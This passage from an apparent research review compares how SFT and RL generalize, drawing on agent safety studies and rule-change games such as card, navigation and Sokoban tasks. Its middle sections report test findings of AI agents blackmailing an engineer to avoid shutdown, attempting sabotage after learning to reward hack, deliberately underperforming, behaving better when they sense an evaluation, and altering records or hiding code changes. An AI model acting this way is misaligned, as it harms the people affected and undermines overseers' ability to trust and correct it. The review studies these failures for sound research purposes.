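In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even under a system prompt that stressed safety, they counted 219 runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and also refused in words. They scored the refusal on the last message, after all tool calls had ended, so some models may have acted first and refused afterward. Refusing afterward would be less contradictory, but it would not reduce the harm to someone whose records the agent had already retrieved.

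Neither team trained a model, so their results cannot show whether more refusal training in chat would help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls anywhere in the data. The test used 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. Three models gave a clean result:

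| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

These three still fetched the page for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests to summarize it, so they had not stopped using the tool altogether. The other four are harder to interpret because one lost about a fifth of its harmless calls, two stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The training data contained only text answers, so some models may have learned to answer every request in text. *Beyond SFT* (2025) similarly reports that the benefit of SFT in safety training for reasoning models depended on the dataset and the model family.

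In this test, refusal transferred from chat to tool use, but only partially and unreliably. The test used SFT with one training run per model, and the only action it measured was reading a page. Fewer tool calls do not guarantee less harm. Before extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2 percent of its responses were harmful.

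A policy can also become safer by becoming less useful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained agents with DPO on simulated tool-use tasks. Across all training configurations, safer agents tended to be less helpful, with results falling close to a single line ($R^2=0.77$). The effects of safety training largely persisted through later training for helpfulness. Training on both goals at once produced another point on the same line, even though the dataset contained responses that were both safe and helpful.

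### Chat-based RLHF and agentic tasks

The clearest test of RLHF itself is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the cheating, including by attempting sabotage. The researchers then applied RLHF with standard chat-like prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Using a more varied set of RLHF prompts was one of the remedies that worked.

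This experiment was designed to produce a badly behaved model, but Anthropic's ordinary models had a related problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates it using "agentic misalignment" tests, in which a model acts as an agent in a fictional company and has a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

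Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of this to a gap in training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the alignment data was chat-based RLHF data without tool use. When they ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and soon leveled off. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AI characters behave in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that training had tied good conduct to a particular character in a particular setting.

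They also ran a controlled comparison with reinforcement learning. The baseline training prompts contained a harmful request from a user, with at most a short system prompt. The modified version kept the user's message but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human was always in the conversation, so the training still looked quite unlike the tests. Conduct on the tests nevertheless improved faster than with the baseline prompts. The team calls the effect substantial in the post's introduction and "small but significant" in the results section, and the second description is probably safer. Since the team changed both the tools and the system prompts, the tools may not account for all of the difference.

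Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to agentic tasks. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of complete agent runs, in which refusal was an available action, and rewarded the better run. They report that harmful behavior fell by up to 50 percent and that the improvement held across models and domains. The 50 percent figure is the best case, so the typical reduction is smaller.

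### Examples of good conduct and reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues then asked what kind of data transfers best. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker. The team says the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning but gives no figures.

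| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| An agent declines a temptation much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning in the response | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising. Its training situations closely resembled the tests, and every response showed the right behavior, yet the rate barely moved. The advice data looked far less like the tests. In it the user has the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the tests the model has the dilemma and can act. It still matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. (The introduction to the post gives the resulting rate as zero, but the later comparisons imply about 1 percent.)

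The team's conclusion that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action is plausible, but the responses being compared differed in more than whether they included reasons. The responses behind the 15 percent figure came from the model itself, filtered to remove bad conduct. SFT changes a model most when the training text is something the model would rarely have written, so training on its own typical good answers may have had little effect. To get the better responses, the team added instructions about values while generating the data and removed those instructions before training, which made the responses less like the model's usual ones.

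In the last step of making the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. In an experiment that skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The original answers were also advice on ethical dilemmas and were generated with instructions to follow the constitution. Advice with some ethical content was therefore not enough, and much of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

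The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit, which covered many kinds of misconduct and was not the target of the training. The audit is stronger evidence of transfer than the three tests, because the team tuned its datasets while watching results on those tests. The models trained on situations resembling the tests did worse on the audit, even with 85 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike these. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

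*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that training a model to take on a safe role generalized better to unfamiliar safety tests than standard SFT did. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. When they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, the versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout.

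Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one set citing affordability and the other pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, each model applied the value from its own documents to other questions. Because the fine-tuning examples fit both values, good performance on them could not show which one a model had learned.

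### How good conduct can depend on the prompt

A conditional policy changes its behavior according to some recognizable feature of the prompt. If that feature is present in every training prompt, the policy can earn full reward in training and behave quite differently without it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a language model as a mixture of $N$ fixed policies:

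$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x)+\dots+w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model responds as policy $i$. It is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, where $\eta_i$ is a number that training can adjust, and the weights add up to 1. Let $r_i$ be that policy's average reward on the training prompts, and $\bar R=\sum_i w_i r_i$ the average for the whole mixture. If training changes only the weights, and does so by small steps in the direction that raises reward, then

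$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Policies that earn less than the best one eventually lose all their weight. The equation does not include prompts outside the training set. Suppose one policy is honest everywhere and another is honest only on the kinds of prompts used in training. Both have the same $r_i$, so the reward cannot favor the one that is honest everywhere. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows. If the policy that is honest only on training prompts starts with more weight than the one that is honest everywhere, that ratio therefore increases during training.

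To test the idea, they deliberately built such a mixture. They took easy multiple-choice science questions and put a label, A or B, in front of each. They then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers.

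Accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. It responded almost every time as Alice, who refuses questions labeled B. Training on B instead of A reversed the pattern. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46 to 92 percent under the trained label and fell from 44 percent to zero under the other.

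The effect also occurs without explicit labels. In another version, the two kinds of prompts came from different question sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17 to 34 percent but reduced accuracy on science from 37 percent to zero. In a third version, each prompt included a year, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This suggests that regularly retraining a model on recent prompts may not keep it reliable.

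These results depend heavily on how the mixtures were constructed. None included a policy that answered every prompt, so reinforcement learning had no generally helpful policy to select. The experiments show that reward on one kind of prompt can strengthen a policy that fails on another. Barzdukas and colleagues present them as demonstrations that this can happen, not as estimates of how often ordinary training creates such policies.

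### When the model recognizes a test

A conditional policy is hardest to detect when it depends on whether the prompt looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell evaluations from real use. It confounds any comparison of conduct before and after training, because a lower rate of misconduct may mean either that training improved conduct generally or that the model got better at recognizing tests.

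Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training against covert actions carries over to new situations in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, in this case about honesty and openness. The team measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the team also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated and more when they are unaware. Awareness could therefore explain part of the improvement, and the rates in real use could be higher.

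The problem has since affected safety assessments of released models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Counting such mentions misses any awareness that a model doesn't express. Training can also make alignment tests less reliable. Barzdukas and colleagues cite an argument by Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan that Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior on alignment tests seriously undermined those tests, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model on similar ones. If they are right, the model's near-zero blackmail rate is even weaker evidence than the broader audit suggests.

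Artificial tests may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as a fictional AI would. If so, an obviously staged scenario could produce more misconduct than a realistic one. The size and direction of the bias probably depend on the model and the test.

Even a model that never recognizes a test can misbehave more often in situations the tests do not cover. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent runs of one kind of situation, its true rate of misconduct there is probably below about 0.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). That limit does not apply to other kinds of situations. Suppose the tests represent 95 percent of what a model encounters in use, and it misbehaves half the time in the remaining 5 percent. Its overall rate of misconduct is then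 2.5 percent, even if it passes every test. More runs of the same tests cannot reveal this, though new kinds of tests might.

According to the shorter account of *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out serious misconduct in other scenarios. Anthropic researchers later tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found some that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

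## Game and navigation experiments that change the rules after training

Rule-based games avoid many of the difficulties of measuring conduct, because a program checks each answer and an experimenter can change one rule without changing the rest of the task. Chu and colleagues based their claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes on two such environments, a card game called GeneralPoints and a street-navigation simulator called V-IRL. Two other teams have since repeated the card-game experiment, one with different training data and the other with many more measurements during training. Both reproduced the basic result but gave different explanations for it.

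### One hand of cards under two rules

GeneralPoints is the game of making 24 from four cards, which a solver first checks for a solution. The model lists the cards, writes the number each one stands for, and gives a formula. J, Q and K count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the rule-change test. Suppose the hand is an ace (which counts as 1), a 3, a K and a 6:

| | Training rule | Test rule |
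|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1, 3, 10, 6 | 1, 3, 13, 6 |
| A correct formula | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 | 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24 |

Putting 13 into the old formula gives 33, so the policy has to find a new one. It can fail by still counting the K as 10, or by counting it correctly and getting the arithmetic wrong. The success rate does not distinguish between these errors, although only the first is a failure to follow the prompt. Every test hand contains at least one face card, and so at least one number above 10.

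The policy has up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback from the verifier between attempts, and a hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. During reinforcement learning, a correct formula scores 5 points and a legal formula with the wrong total scores −1. A formula that uses numbers not on the cards scores −2, and any other illegal formula scores −3.

In V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real streets, one action at a time. To turn, it chooses among eight compass directions in training, but among left, right, slightly left and slightly right in the test. The correct action for "First, turn left to face east" therefore changes from turning east to turning left. The actions for moving forward and stopping stay the same.

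In the examples that Chu and colleagues print, each instruction to turn contains both the relative and the compass direction, so the policy can answer under the new rules by copying "left" from its prompt instead of "east". This is much easier than finding a new formula, and it probably helps explain why the starting model did far better in navigation than in cards under the new rules.

Each environment has a text version (GP-L and V-IRL-L) and a version with images (GP-VL and V-IRL-VL). In the image versions, the model has to read the cards from a picture or recognize landmarks in street photographs.

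### Results from the same starting checkpoint

All the main experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. Chu and colleagues first gave it some SFT on the task so that it would answer in the right format. From that checkpoint, they continued with SFT in one set of runs and with PPO in another, and compared the two at equal compute. They estimated compute as

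$$C_{\mathrm{SFT}}=6N(D_{\mathrm{init}}+D_{\mathrm{SFT}}),\qquad C_{\mathrm{RL}}=6N(D_{\mathrm{init}}+D_{\mathrm{RL}})+2N D_{\mathrm{buffer}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_{\mathrm{init}}$ the number of tokens in the first round of SFT, and $D_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the numbers of training tokens after it. The last term is the cost of generating responses. For the card game, they estimated $D_{\mathrm{buffer}}$ at about six times $D_{\mathrm{RL}}$, so each RL training token costs $18N$ operations and each SFT token $6N$. Equal compute therefore lets SFT train on about three times as many tokens after the shared checkpoint. That sounds like an advantage for SFT, but it is a disadvantage if long SFT is what causes the damage. (Equal compute is also different from equal data, which Hou and colleagues matched in their experiments on mathematics.)

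These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Test | Measure | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-L | Hands solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| V-IRL-L | Correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| GP-VL | Hands solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL-VL | Correct steps | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved all four scores and SFT reduced all four, an unusually consistent result, but most of the final gap comes from SFT's decline. In GP-L, RL finished 11.6 points ahead of SFT because SFT fell 8.1 points and RL gained 3.5. In V-IRL-L, SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 of the 90.5 points. These results are stronger evidence that further SFT does damage than that RL generalizes.

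The card scores are also low in absolute terms. After RL, the policy failed on 85 percent of text hands under the new rule, even with five attempts and feedback after each one. It had not learned to make 24 from arbitrary numbers. The navigation scores are much higher, partly because they count single steps. Neither method completed more than 1 percent of whole routes in V-IRL-VL under the new rule. A policy with 45 percent accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route about 0.03 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

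One repeated error could produce the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent in text navigation without a complete loss of the ability to navigate. A route ends if the policy gets a step wrong on both of its attempts, and the routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn. A policy that keeps giving compass directions would fail on the first step and never reach the forward moves, which it might still get right. The paper includes an example of this failure, in which an overtrained policy answers "northwest" although the prompt allows only left and right.

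Two printed test prompts for the card game contradict themselves. The task description gives the new card values, but the description of the output format still counts J, Q and K as 10. This error may appear only in the figures. If the actual test prompts contained it too, the scores under the new rule would be too low, possibly by different amounts for different policies.

### Changing the images instead of the rules

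In other tests, Chu and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. In the card game, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RL raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent. In the navigation task, they trained on 1,000 routes in New York and tested on an existing benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities. The score rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent with RL and fell to 11.1 percent with SFT. The best earlier result on this benchmark was 44.0 percent, from a two-model system that relied on a closed OpenAI model.

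With 18 routes, these percentages correspond to 3 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. The gain from RL is large even for such a small test. The decline after SFT is only one route, so it shows little more than that SFT did not help.

SFT never learned the image version of the card game well. The team tried several learning rates and froze parts of the network, but no SFT run solved more than 30 percent of hands, even under the training conditions. The low score on red cards is not good evidence of memorization, since a policy that had memorized the task would do well on the black cards it was trained on. As training continued, the model read the cards more accurately under RL and less accurately under SFT. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the reasoning tokens and neglected the smaller number of tokens that identify the cards. The RL reward also included a 1.5-point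 penalty for misreading a card.

### Feedback, format and too much SFT

The gain from RL in the card game depended heavily on the number of attempts. Chu and colleagues trained versions of GP-L with different limits, using the same amount of compute for each:

| Attempts allowed | Change in success under the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.48 points |
| 3 | +2.15 points |
| 5 | +2.99 points |
| 10 | +5.99 points |

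The policy gained almost nothing with a single attempt, the usual setup in RLVR. More attempts give the policy more information during training, but they also make success easier at test time, so the comparison does not isolate what the policy learned. Training with ten attempts and testing with one would have helped separate these effects.

RL also needed a suitable starting point. Every run failed when the team applied RL directly to the base model, which wrote long, unstructured answers and in one case began a Python program to search for a formula without finishing it. The verifier could not extract an answer from such responses, so there was nothing to reward. The team notes that this does not contradict the success of DeepSeek-R1, which used RL without prior SFT, because the base models differ. RL also failed to restore a navigation policy that extensive SFT had left with less than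 1 percent accuracy under the new rule.

The overtrained policy failed for a different reason. SFT had made "left" and "right" very unlikely, and RL under the compass rule never rewards those words, so it does not directly make them likely again.

In the main comparison, RL training included errors and feedback, while each SFT example contained only a correct answer. Chu and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference in generalization by running SFT on card-game examples whose prompts included earlier errors and the verifier's replies. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT, not from the data. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because every example still used the same values for the face cards, so the model could learn to answer correctly without reading the rule.

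### Training instructions that never varied

Lin and colleagues tested this possibility with two smaller text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right, and the test prompts used numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. After ordinary SFT, both models solved more than 90 percent of puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones.

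The team suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions. An instruction that is the same in every training example doesn't help predict the correct answer, so a model can reach a low loss without using it. To test this, they built "fake" environments that put new instructions in the prompt but still scored answers by the old ones. A model that ignored the instructions would do as well there as in training, while one that followed them would fail. The Qwen model solved 93 percent of the fake Sokoban puzzles and the Llama model solved 90 percent. In the card game, Llama solved 71 percent of ordinary hands and 68 percent of fake ones.

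This is strong evidence because a model that makes the suspected error scores high in the fake environment, whereas an ordinary test only shows that something went wrong. That error does not explain every case, however. Qwen's accuracy fell from 61 percent on ordinary hands to 23 percent when the face cards counted as 5, but it solved only 1 percent of the fake hands, so it was not simply clinging to the old rule.

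The remedy was to vary the instructions in training. For Sokoban, the team gave the four moves random words as names in each example. For cards, they trained with several values for the face cards, such as all 8, all 9, or 7 for J, 8 for Q and 9 for K. They also tried chain-of-thought examples, which contain written reasoning before the answer, with and without varied instructions. The card results for Llama were:

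| Training | J, Q, K = 10 | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after a little SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules largely solved the problem when face cards counted as 5, but it barely helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' original test. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 71 percent on the first test and 7 percent on the second. Reasoning examples made the difference on the second test, even when the training rule never changed. Lin and colleagues' own results on that test therefore contradict their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures in the original paper.

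A plausible explanation is that the card game is small enough to memorize. If all face cards count as 10, there are only 715 possible sets of four numbers, some of which have no solution. The team drew its 10,000 training examples from 800,000 produced by Chu and colleagues, so many sets must appear repeatedly, and a model can learn which formula goes with which numbers. When the face cards count as 5, the numbers still lie between 1 and 10, so a model that applies the new rule can reuse a familiar formula. When they count as 11, 12 and 13, the model gets sets of numbers it has never seen, and following the instruction is no longer enough.

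This would also mean that a high score under the training rule reflects recall as well as arithmetic. Written reasoning lets the model try combinations and check them before it answers, which helps with any set of numbers. Consistent with this, the reasoning-trained models solved about 80 percent of hands that included a number from 14 to 19, while the models trained on answers alone solved 2 to 4 percent, with or without varied rules.

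Sokoban gave the opposite result. When arbitrary symbols named the moves, Qwen scored 22 percent with reasoning alone, 84 percent with varied instructions alone, and 100 percent with both. Renaming the moves does not make the puzzle harder, so reading the instructions matters most in this test.

Lin and colleagues also kept the training data unchanged and penalized SFT for moving away from the starting model. With the strongest KL penalty, Llama's success rate in Sokoban rose from 0 to 77 percent with arbitrary symbols but reached only 9 percent with letters, and it fell from 92 to 78 percent with the original names. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves some instruction following, but less reliably than training on data that requires it.

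### Where the reasoning examples came from

The best SFT models in this study were trained on the output of a model that had already been through RL. To produce the reasoning examples, the team further tuned Qwen3-8B, which already had strong reasoning training, with RL on each game. They then sampled sixteen responses per prompt and kept the correct ones. The result shows that the SFT objective can produce a policy that handles new rules, but not that a developer could have obtained the same policy without RL.

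The RL models also began with ten steps of SFT on reasoning examples, because the base models rarely earned a reward without it. On Sokoban with the familiar instructions, Llama reached only 43 percent after RL, while the SFT models reached 99 percent, so it is a weak baseline for them. For all methods, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including those with changed rules. A developer who doesn't know what will change couldn't choose a checkpoint this way, and doing so inflates the results of any method whose scores peak and then fall.

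A large part of the original RL model's difficulty probably came from having to give a formula without room to work one out. With one attempt per hand, Lin and colleagues' RL models solved 80 percent (Qwen) and 76 percent (Llama) of hands with the 11, 12, 13 rule, while RL in the original study reached 15 percent with five attempts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original experiments trained without long chains of thought. Differences in the base models and the training also contribute to the gap.

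### Scores at every stage of SFT

Comparing only the start and end of training can hide what happens in between. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked performance on the card game across more than a thousand SFT checkpoints. They used text versions of the game with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, training the models with face cards worth 10 and testing them with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. They then started RL from many of the SFT checkpoints to see when it helped.

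Performance under the new rule rose quickly and then declined, peaking at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and checkpoint 120 of 800 for Qwen. Llama had learned the output format by checkpoint 50 but solved only 12.4 percent of the test hands, compared with 17.5 percent at checkpoint 140. After that, its accuracy under the training rule kept rising while its accuracy under the new rule fell. The team calls this OOD forgetting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which performance on new examples from the training distribution also gets worse.

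The training measurements did not signal the decline, since the loss under the training rule kept improving. The loss under the new rule was also misleading, because it was already rising while accuracy still improved. Jin and colleagues think this mismatch arose because the model became less likely to write 11, 12 or 13 for a face card, but more likely to find a correct formula when it did. The explanation is reasonable, but the error rates they report for these checkpoints show no clear increase in wrong numbers.

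An earlier draft by an overlapping team, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives the clearest figures for how much RL restores:

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

For Llama, RL recovered 6.4 of the 8.6 points that SFT had lost, or about 75 percent. (The draft's figure of 85 percent does not match these scores.) For Qwen, it recovered nearly all of a much smaller loss. Both papers conclude that RL restores an ability instead of adding one. Including the first column makes RL look more like a repair, whereas the last two columns alone make it appear to create an ability that SFT lacks.

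There is good evidence that RL recovers performance lost late in SFT, but the claim that RL never exceeds the best SFT checkpoint rests on very small differences. The later paper uses 234 test hands, and the percentages in the draft correspond to whole numbers of hands out of 234. They imply that Llama solved 41 hands at its best SFT checkpoint, 21 at the end of SFT and 36 after RL. Each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so the five-hand gap between the best checkpoint and RL, about 2.1 points, is little evidence that RL falls short.

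The best checkpoint's score also benefits from selection, because the highest score among many checkpoints is usually partly due to luck. Llama's score was 15.4 percent at checkpoint 120, 17.5 percent at 140, and 15.0 percent at 150, which is slightly below the score after RL. A fairer comparison would choose the checkpoint on one set of hands and test it on another. The decline from 41 hands to 21 is harder to attribute to chance, and Lin and colleagues saw the same brief rise and fall in most of their runs.

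Jin and colleagues found a similar order of scores in the navigation task and in a third task, where they trained the models to find the rank of a matrix and tested them on determinants. In navigation, accuracy with relative directions peaked close to the start of RL. For Llama, it peaked at checkpoint 45, and RL started at checkpoint 60.

### When RL can repair the damage

RL helped Llama only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200. In that range, the model solved about 40 to 80 percent of hands under the training rule, so PPO had both successes and failures to learn from. At earlier checkpoints, the model solved too few hands to earn regular rewards. In some early runs, the reward increased while the success rate hardly moved, which suggests that the policy had learned to avoid penalties without solving hands. At later checkpoints, the model's answers had become too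 uniform for RL to find alternatives.

This finding is useful in practice because developers can identify the range of SFT checkpoints in which RL works by measuring success under the training rule. They cannot identify the best SFT checkpoint for an unknown future rule without testing that rule. Jin and colleagues therefore compare RL to automatic safeguards against overfitting, which save developers from having to choose when to stop training. RL did slightly reduce accuracy under the training rule.

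It is unclear how general these limits are. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than late ones. It also states that the strongest model after SFT may not be the strongest after RL. The numbers 420 and 1,200 are almost certainly specific to this model, game and learning rate.

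In both papers, Jin and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network. A weight matrix can be factored into directions, called singular vectors, and the amounts by which it stretches its input along them, called singular values. Restoring the values to an earlier state hardly changed the model's performance, while restoring the directions changed it considerably. In the earlier draft, giving an RL-tuned Llama the directions from its SFT checkpoint reduced its success under the new rule from 16.2 to 10.6 percent. For Qwen, the same change reduced it only from 19.8 to 19.0 percent.

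These experiments show where training makes its changes more clearly than why those changes hurt performance. Fine-tuning had barely altered the singular values, so restoring them could not undo much. Restoring the directions undoes most of what the training stage did to the matrix, so unsurprisingly it also removes much of the effect on performance. A more useful test penalized changes to the leading directions during SFT, without any RL. This kept accuracy under the new rule above that of ordinary SFT at nearly every checkpoint, while accuracy under the training rule was similar.

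### The original claim with varied prompts and earlier stopping

Chu and colleagues were right that long SFT on short answers to one fixed prompt can make a model much worse under a new rule. Both later teams reproduced this with other models, and they agree that RL from a suitable SFT checkpoint prepares the model for the new rule better than continuing the same SFT. RL is the safer choice for someone who has only short answers to one fixed prompt as training data and does not know what will change.

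But the SFT objective does not make memorization unavoidable. Lin and colleagues used the same loss and reached 89 percent on the original card test by changing the training examples. Because those examples needed RL-generated reasoning, the result is weaker evidence against RL than the paper's title suggests, but it is still strong evidence against blaming the loss function. Varying the prompts alone gets the model to follow instructions it had ignored but barely helps it with unfamiliar numbers.

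Stopping SFT earlier removes much of RL's apparent advantage on text cards, but only for someone who can identify the right checkpoint. Chu and colleagues may have started RL before or after SFT performance peaked, so the original 3.5-point gain could be recovered performance, a new improvement or some of each. Their comparison of RL with further SFT from the same checkpoint cannot distinguish these possibilities.

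Stopping SFT early is also poor general advice. Ren and colleagues trained models on long reasoning traces and found that performance in other domains first fell and later recovered, often to above the starting model's level. Stopping at the first decline would have missed this recovery. In the card game, which used short answers, performance instead rose and then fell. A model can fit short answers quickly, and continuing to train on them can then weaken its other abilities. A comparison that trains SFT for one fixed length may therefore measure performance after its peak in one experiment and before its recovery in another.

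The image results remain the best evidence that RL can do more than repair SFT damage. An increase from 3 to 14 routes out of 18 is too large to dismiss as noise, and the later teams tested only text. No one appears to have tracked image scores during SFT as those teams did for text, so an earlier SFT checkpoint may have scored better there too, but it would have to be far better than the starting checkpoint to match RL.

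### From small games to ordinary use

These games help show why a policy fails. In the fake environments, an exact program scored every answer and only one part of the prompt had changed, so the results could show that a model was following the old instructions. With ordinary questions, a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge, an ambiguous request or a mistaken judge. A single clear failure in a game is enough to refute the idea that low training loss guarantees instruction following.

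These experiments don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. General assistants train on prompts with many different instructions, so a model that ignored instructions would do badly in training. Training a customer-service model on thousands of examples under one unchanging company policy is much closer to the card game experiment. If the company later changes its refund period from 30 days to 14 and edits only the prompt, the model may continue to say 30. The results suggest that such a company should include several refund periods in its training examples and test the model with one it left out.

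Skills from a small game can also carry over to very different tasks, though this depends on what the training examples contain. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on long reasoning traces from Countdown, another game about combining numbers to reach a target. The model's score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent on competition mathematics (AIME24) and from 44.1 to 53.0 percent on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The researchers attribute these gains to habits that appear in the traces and are useful outside the game, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

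The same training raised the mathematics score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. It also reduced accuracy on a test of following precise instructions, from 64.2 to 61.3 percent for the Qwen model and from 51.1 to 39.6 percent for InternLM. Training on a narrow game can thus improve a model's reasoning on unfamiliar problems while making it less likely to do exactly what its prompt asks.

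## Models trained on mathematics and tested in other domains

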